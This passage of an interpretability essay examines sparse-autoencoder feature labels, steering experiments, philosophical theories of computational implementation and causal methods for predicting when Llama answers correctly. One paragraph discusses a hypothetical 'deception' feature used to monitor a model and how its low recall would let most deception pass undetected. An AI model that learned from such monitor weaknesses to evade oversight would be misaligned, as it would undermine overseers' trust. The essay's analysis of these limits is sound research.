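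Matching several features to a property worked better than matching one, but all the SAEs did much worse than linear probes trained directly on the image model's activations, so the activations contained information that did not appear as separate features. Top-K SAEs matched the bird labels better as they grew, up to 2,048 features, but responded less reliably to the edited pictures. Their apparent improvement came partly from correlations that no longer held under controlled edits. Klotz and colleagues recommend SAEs of moderate size.

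The edited pictures are better evidence than correlations alone that a feature tracks a property. But Klotz and colleagues changed the pictures, not the activations inside the model, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the feature.

### Random networks and repeated training

Researchers often score feature labels by having a language model write a label for a feature and testing how well it predicts where the feature fires. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that these scores do not separate trained networks from networks with random weights. This is probably because even a random network's activations depend on which word it receives. An SAE can therefore find a feature that fires on the word "bridge", and the label "bridge" will predict its firing correctly, even though the network has learned nothing about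 bridges. A good score is evidence that the label describes a pattern in the text, but researchers need to compare it with the score for a random network before concluding that training produced the feature.

Klotz and colleagues made the opposite comparison, keeping the trained image model but replacing the trained SAE with a random one. Their F1 and picture-editing scores fell sharply, as valid measures should. But a popular score, which measures whether the images that activate a feature resemble one another, hardly changed. So some measures of interpretability can't show whether the SAE has learned anything, though this doesn't mean that every SAE result is an artefact.

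Features can also differ between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on activations from Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features across runs. If an SAE simply listed the features the model uses, we would expect much more agreement.

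*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) makes this result less worrying. It found that the features that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare details of wording. In an artificial example, different SAEs also found the same low-dimensional subspace but divided it into features differently. Two SAEs might similarly find the same plane for colour in activation space but use different directions in it as features. The plane would then be a better candidate for what the network represents than either set of directions.

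### The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. They found a feature that was active for both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When researchers added to the model's activations along this feature's direction, the model began to mention the bridge in reply to most questions. Anthropic let the public try this version for 24 hours. It recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10, and it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day when asked for a love story.

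Anthropic took results like these as evidence that the features are "a faithful part of how the model internally represents the world". The results give this claim some support, because the label came from what the model was reading when the feature was active, yet it also correctly predicted what the model would write when researchers turned the feature up. A label chosen at random would almost never do this.

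However, the demonstration shows that the feature can control the output, not what it means when the model runs normally. For example, a feature might normally register fog, but later layers might respond to unusually high values by making the word "bridge" more likely, because fog and bridges often occur together in the training data. Turning the feature up would then make the model write about bridges, even though the feature normally indicates fog. A feature that prepares the model to *write* "bridge" would also produce the same result as one that registers that the text is about a bridge. A steering direction can also be a parasite feature, which combines an internal distinction with an unrelated effect on the output.

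Five months after the original paper, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and politics. Within a moderate range, steering often had the expected effect without much harming the model's general abilities. Turning up a feature labelled as an anti-abortion stance, for example, made the model choose anti-abortion answers 50 per cent more often. Stronger steering made the model worse at general knowledge questions, and sometimes unusable.

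Other effects were harder to predict from the labels. A feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the model's score for gender bias by 10 per cent and its score for age bias by 13 per cent. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, although it did not appear to fire on texts about immigration. A feature labelled as being about immigration increased them by 3.9 per cent. Anthropic concluded that a feature's effects on the output need not match the contexts in which it fires.

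Steering is more informative when researchers keep activations within their normal range and predict a specific result. In Othello-GPT, changing one disc from "yours" to "mine" should make certain moves legal and others illegal, and the model's predictions changed accordingly. "The model will talk about bridges more" is a much vaguer prediction. A better test of the bridge feature would be to turn it off while the model reads about the Golden Gate Bridge. If the model uses the feature to keep track of the bridge, it should get worse at questions about the bridge but not at questions about, say, the Eiffel Tower.

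### Labels as working hypotheses

Researchers can accept most of these criticisms and still defend labelling. They can treat the label "bridges" as a hypothesis that the feature will fire on new texts about bridges and that turning it up will lead the model to mention them. They don't have to claim that they have found the model's concept of a bridge, and they can replace the label if these predictions fail. An SAE may have millions of features, and researchers need a rough description of each to decide which ones to investigate. Paulo and Belrose take a similar view, calling an SAE's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

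Othello-GPT shows how imperfect labels can be useful. "Black" and "white" were not the simplest labels for the model's states, but they were close enough for Li and colleagues to find the board state inside the model and change its moves as they predicted. Their unexpectedly poor results with linear probes then gave others a reason to try different labels. If researchers had refused to label anything until they were sure of the right concepts, they might have taken much longer to find "mine" and "yours".

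This defence works only if researchers test their labels on more than the strongest examples. How accurate a label needs to be depends on its use. Suppose an engineer monitors a model with a feature labelled "deception", which has the same precision and recall as the invented bridge feature. An activation would be worth investigating, since nine out of ten would be correct. But the feature would fail to activate in nine out of ten cases of deception, so the absence of an activation would be very little reason to trust the model.

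## Whether these claims describe the network or the interpreter's choices

A researcher can change a feature's label from "bridges" to "things that hang from cables" without changing the network. Philosophers disagree about whether the algorithm attributed to a network is also the interpreter's choice. Realists think a network either implements the three-step matching algorithm or doesn't, whatever anyone says about it. Others think people apply computational descriptions for their own purposes, and that nothing in the network makes one description the true one.

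### The realist position

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) defends realism as part of an argument about consciousness. Some critics say that computation can't make a system conscious, because a system computes something only if an observer interprets it that way. Ma and Kanai reply that this confuses interpretation with implementation. Observers interpret a system when they call a voltage "1" or a hidden state "cat". Implementation depends on how the system's states cause one another, which researchers can test by intervening. Engineers choose the name "1" and the threshold for a high voltage, but whether that voltage switches the next transistor depends on the circuit.

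Ma and Kanai separate three choices, which they call tiers, that researchers make when they describe a system:

- They choose labels, which are names for the system's states.
- They choose a partition, which covers where the system ends, which variables describe it and which interventions to consider.
- They choose a grain, which is how finely to divide the states of those variables.

Ma and Kanai accept that labels are arbitrary. Alexander Lerchner, one of the critics, points out that we could read the same sequence of voltages as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or as stock-market prices. Ma and Kanai also accept that researchers have to choose a partition, but they think the system's own responses to interventions can then determine the right grain.

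Lerchner objects that choosing a partition is already interpretation, because anyone who picks out a "hidden state" has labelled part of the system. Ma and Kanai answer that a partition can be wrong in a way that a label can't. A researcher who says that certain units carry the second comparison is wrong if changing those units never affects the answer. Swapping the names 0 and 1 doesn't change any predictions, so no experiment could show that the swap is wrong.

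This is a good answer to the charge that partitions are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that only one partition is right. The circuit with the idle comparison fits two descriptions, one in terms of its original variables and one in terms of the matching algorithm's. Both make only true predictions if each comes with its own set of interventions. Ma and Kanai say that a partition is worse if it hides stable relations that a rival reveals, though they don't claim that the evidence always picks out one partition. The matching algorithm does hide the fact that one of the circuit's variables has no effect on the answer. But this is a fact about what happens when we change that variable by itself, and choosing the partition includes deciding whether to count that change as a basic intervention.

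#### Letting the system choose the grain

One way to choose a grain is to maximise *effective information*. For a simple device, we can calculate this by setting the inputs to every combination equally often and measuring how many bits of information they give about the output. Shagrir's device, whose voltages can be low, medium or high, scores about 0.99 bits if we treat these as three separate digits. It scores 0.81 bits if we group medium with low, so that it computes AND, or with high, so that it computes OR.

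Anyone who does this calculation will prefer the three-digit description, which is the kind of agreement Ma and Kanai want. But we can't use the measure to choose between AND and OR if a task calls for two digits, and other measures can favour other grains. Ma and Kanai accept that researchers have to choose a measure, and say that the choice depends on their theory of consciousness. Someone who only wants to know how a network compares shapes would need a different reason for choosing a measure.

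#### Two requirements

Ma and Kanai also set two requirements for a computational property to belong to the system itself. The property must hold under any relabelling that preserves the causal structure, and it must depend on how the system's variables constrain one another, as shown by interventions. Computing AND fails the relabelling requirement, because swapping 0 and 1 turns AND into OR. Having one digit that the system outputs only when both inputs are that digit meets this requirement.

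Their example of a system that meets both requirements is a Hopfield network, whose units influence one another until they settle into one of several stored patterns. The network returns to the same pattern after a small disturbance but may settle into another after a larger one. A lookup table can give the same outputs without responding to disturbances in this way.

The requirement that variables constrain one another is too strict for implementation in general. In the hand-built matching network, influence runs only from input to output, and neither comparison affects the other. Read strictly, the requirement rules out this network, although the network clearly makes both comparisons. This need not be a problem for Ma and Kanai, who want to know which computations could be relevant to consciousness. For claims about algorithms, we can keep the intervention test and drop the requirement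 of mutual influence.

### Computation as a norm that people impose

In *Computation in Physical Systems: a Normative Mapping Account*, Paul Schweizer (2019) defends the simple mapping account, which most philosophers want to repair. Schweizer accepts that almost any physical system maps to almost any computation, and concludes that no deep fact separates real implementations from false ones. When we say that a device computes, we hold it to a rule we chose. A burning computer still obeys the laws of physics, and malfunctions only by the standard of the program we wanted it to run.

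In one argument, Schweizer considers a person who works through a Turing machine's instructions with pencil and paper. The machine adds one to a number written as a row of 1s, and the person draws the tape after each step. According to Schweizer, no drawing causes the next one, yet the series of drawings still implements the machine. We can confirm this by checking the drawings against the rules, without knowing how anyone produced them. Similarly, who moves the pieces doesn't affect whether a game of chess is legal.

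This doesn't show that causes are irrelevant. The person has to look at each drawing to make the next. If someone erased a 1 halfway through, the later drawings would usually be different, so the person and the paper together have the causal structure that Chalmers requires. Schweizer's other example, a finished series of steps displayed on a screen, lacks this structure. But many people would call it a record of a computation, and Ma and Kanai explicitly exclude recordings.

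Schweizer also argues that counterfactual conditions are arbitrary. No physical device can handle every input that an abstract machine can. A pocket calculator limited to six digits can't add a million to a million, but we still say that it adds. Schweizer thinks that only our purposes can settle how many inputs a device must be able to handle. The argument shows that implementation comes in degrees, but there can be a large and objective difference between a calculator that handles billions of sums and a rock that somebody has labelled, after the event, with the answer to one sum.

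The argument about mistakes is harder to answer. Suppose a device adds correctly on 50,000 test inputs, but a hidden fault makes it give wrong answers for some larger numbers. We could say that it computes addition and sometimes fails, or that it perfectly computes some other function. Schweizer thinks there is no fact of the matter, because "wrong" depends on what we wanted from the device. The same problem arises with the matching network that treats a square and a pentagon as a match. A realist can appeal to the device's design or a network's training. Schweizer replies that designers' purposes are still human purposes, and that evolution has no purposes at all.

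Schweizer does recognise an important difference between mappings, which is that we can use a laptop, but not Putnam's rock, to find answers we didn't already know. For Schweizer this separates useful mappings from useless ones, not true from false. Yet Schweizer also calls predictive success an objective criterion. If so, it is a fact about the laptop that one simple mapping keeps giving correct predictions, and a realist could reasonably say that "implements" was meant to describe this fact.

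### Explaining without a theory of computation

Richmond's *How Computation Explains* rejects the assumption, usual among philosophers, that we can't understand computational explanations until we know what makes something a computer. Scientists often borrow tools from one field to use in another. They have used fluid dynamics to study traffic jams and epidemic models to study disinformation, without deciding that traffic is a fluid or that disinformation is a virus. Hospital teams have learned from Formula 1 pit crews how to hand over patients after surgery, and we can understand why this works without a theory of what makes something a racing car.

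Richmond thinks cognitive scientists borrow from computer science in the same way. They want to know which causes inside the brain turn a stimulus into behaviour, and computer science has good tools for describing such processes. For example, scientists describe early colour vision as adding up the responses of different types of cell in the eye, weighting the sums, and then adding and subtracting the results. Computer science also gives them ways to ask how many steps a process takes, how efficient it is, and how simple operations combine into complex ones. The explanation succeeds if it describes the causes correctly, and calling the brain a computer adds nothing to it.

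Putnam's rock then poses no problem for this view, because there is no category of computers for it to belong to. Richmond argues that scientists also wouldn't accept a model of a rock as an adding machine just because some mapping matches the rock's states to the model. A neuroscientist whose only evidence for a model of memory was that *some* mapping connected it to the brain "would be laughed out of the lab meeting". Scientists' existing knowledge of the parts of the brain involved in memory limits what the model's terms may stand for.

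Richmond's approach suits neural networks in some ways. It implies that computational explanations should work best for systems that a design process has shaped to turn inputs into suitable outputs, and training is such a process. Researchers also rarely need to ask whether a network is a computer. But they know less about the roles of a network's parts than Richmond's reply assumes, and finding those roles is usually the point of their work. A proposed rotation of activation space doesn't seem absurd to them, and a more flexible map could seem just as reasonable until someone tests it on a network with random weights. Richmond also requires a model to capture the system's causal structure, which calls for a definition of "capture". Causal abstraction is an attempt to provide one, and it doesn't require an account of what a computer is.

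### A minimal notion of implementation

Geiger, Harding and Icard take a position between these views. Like the realists, they treat implementation as a matter of causal structure. Once we specify which translations are allowed, whether a network implements an algorithm doesn't depend on anybody's interests. But if we allow every translation, most true claims of implementation explain very little, and which ones are explanatory depends partly on what we want to know.

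Researchers have seen only a small sample of what a network does and almost always want to know more, such as what it would do on other inputs or how it will change with further training. The task itself may also be vague, since no list of examples fully defines "summarise this text".

On this view, most of what researchers mean when they say that a network implements an algorithm therefore depends on our interests. But it isn't arbitrary, because researchers choose which new cases to test and the network determines whether their predictions are right. Schweizer and a realist could both agree with this. They would still disagree about the word "implements", but they would have no reason to run different experiments.

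### Why a native algorithm should carry over to new inputs

Geiger and colleagues contrast states that are *native* to how a network works with states that are foreign to it. Suppose that a matching network has learned from shapes and faces, and we now show it arrows. If its later layers respond to a native state for "the second pair match", we can break the prediction into two parts:

1. Do two arrows pointing the same way put the network into the state that two matching faces did?
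2. Does that state still have its usual effect on the answer?

Only the first part is new. Earlier experiments with shapes and faces give us evidence about the second, because the later layers receive the same kind of state as before. If both answers are yes, the network should handle arrows correctly without having learned anything else.

A contrived mapping doesn't help us in this way. The table in the proof about unrestricted maps has no entry for the hidden state that a pair of arrows produces. We could add one, but we would have to work it out ourselves, and we couldn't use the old entries to predict what the network will do. The flexible maps that seemed to find an algorithm in a random Pythia model had this weakness, since they stopped working when the test used new names.

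The argument assumes that arrows produce a state like one the researchers had tested, and that the network doesn't handle them by a separate route. Either assumption might be wrong. Parasite features still controlled Llama's answers when the test used new words, so success with interventions on new inputs isn't enough. A harder test is to predict what the network does when nobody has altered its activations. The parasite that linked food to positive reviews should fail this test, because Llama doesn't normally judge a review by whether it is about food.

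### Predicting when a language model will be right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried a test of this harder kind. They asked whether variables located on familiar inputs could predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer unfamiliar ones correctly. They used five tasks, each with an algorithm from earlier research:

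- choosing the name that isn't repeated in a sentence, with a variable for that name's position;
- judging whether a price lies between two limits, with one variable for each limit;
- naming the country a city is in, with a variable for the country;
- answering multiple-choice questions, with a variable for the position of the chosen option;
- refusing to identify passages from Harry Potter after an instruction not to discuss the books, with a variable for refusal.

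For each task they made two kinds of unfamiliar input without changing the task itself. For example, they changed the currency symbol in the price task and replaced American names with those of ancient Chinese poets in the name task. The model's accuracy always fell, sometimes sharply. Rewording the name task lowered it from 98 to 71 per cent.

Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, works as follows for the city task:

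1. Use distributed alignment search on familiar inputs to find the state that carries the country.
2. Run the model on a new input, perhaps one about Osaka, and record that state and the model's answer.
3. Copy the state into the model's runs on several familiar inputs that it answered correctly.
4. Count how often the model now gives the answer that it gave for Osaka.

If the copied state nearly always produces the same answer in other runs, the model probably reached that answer in its usual way, and the method predicts that the answer is right. Suppose instead that the prompt began with examples of cities in Suriname, and the model wrongly said that Osaka is in Suriname. If the copied state produces "Japan" in other runs, something other than the country variable must have caused the answer, and the method predicts a mistake.

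Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's confidence, the probability it gave to the words of its answer. They also trained linear probes to tell right answers from wrong ones, using activations at the last word or symbol of the prompt. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The confidence column gives the best of four versions.

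| Unfamiliar input | Confidence | Probe at end of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price task, new currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Name task, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| City task, examples from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice, misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |
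| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings, and it improved the average score by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. Its advantage was much less clear on familiar inputs. In the price task, the probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.955 on familiar inputs, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation, but the probe's score fell sharply when the currency changed, apparently because it had learned signs of a right answer that didn't carry over.

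Another comparison varied how familiar the input was. When the examples in the city task came from Vietnam, the model's accuracy hardly fell, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored about 0.93. When they came from Suriname, accuracy dropped from 90 to 72 per cent. Confidence then scored 0.74 at best, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93. We would expect this if the located state is part of the method the model uses when it answers correctly.

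#### How far the results support the algorithms

Some of the advantage may come from the procedure rather than the variable. When Huang and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on the located variable in the price task, it scored 0.693 with the new currency, only a little better than the probe at the end of the prompt. In the reworded name task, a probe on everything *except* the variable scored higher than a probe on the variable (0.749 versus 0.665). In the multiple-choice and Harry Potter tasks, the located variable was at the end of the prompt, so we can learn little about whether location matters by comparing the two probes.

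The algorithms also varied in quality. The one for multiple choice describes how the model selects an option, but not how it works out the answer to a question about algebra or international law. On familiar multiple-choice questions, confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation, at 0.810 against 0.785. Huang and colleagues see the results as evidence that even a partial account of a mechanism can help with prediction.

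States that gave better control over the model usually predicted its correctness better, but some states in early layers had very high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) and still predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these states easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. They suggest that if two candidate locations for a variable have similar IIA, researchers should prefer the one that predicts correctness better. This criterion for choosing between mappings doesn't depend on whether the maps are linear, although the experiments used only linear maps.

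Internal states other than causal variables can also help with prediction. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, trained small transformers to recognise balanced parentheses, using examples that fitted more than one rule. They could use attention patterns to predict how the models would treat new cases, without intervening. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses circuits to predict generalisation in three case studies of language models, and *Inside-Out* uses circuits in image models to estimate performance on new, unlabelled data. So a good prediction doesn't by itself show that a researcher has found the algorithm, because an internal state could predict a network's mistakes without causing them.

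### What prediction can show about content

Success on new inputs is evidence about how widely a state applies. If the state for "the second pair match" works for arrows as well as for shapes and faces, it more plausibly represents sameness in general. Prediction can't determine what the inputs mean, though, because the hand-built matching network gives the same outputs whether its numbers stand for shapes or for faces.

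New inputs can also fail to distinguish between two possible contents. The variables in the price task might represent whether one *price* is higher than another, or only whether one *number* is higher than another. Huang and colleagues changed the currency symbol on all three amounts at once, so both descriptions predict the same answers. A more informative test would give the limits in dollars and the item's price in Turkish lira. If the limits are 10 and 20 dollars and the item costs 15 lira, its number is between the limits but its price is far below the lower one.

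Counterfactual simulation is also poor at detecting simple misrepresentation. Suppose that the model's country state for Osaka carries "China" and the model answers "China". Copying that state into other runs would produce "China" every time. The method would then predict with high confidence that the answer was right, because it checks the answer only against the state. Its high scores on the city task therefore suggest that few of the model's mistakes there were of this kind.

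The researchers also decided what counted as correct. In the Harry Potter task, a model that truthfully names the book has made a mistake, because it was instructed to refuse. Schweizer's point about norms holds in this case. The experiments can show that a state reliably helps the model do what the researchers count as success, but a different standard would make some of the right answers wrong without changing anything in the model.
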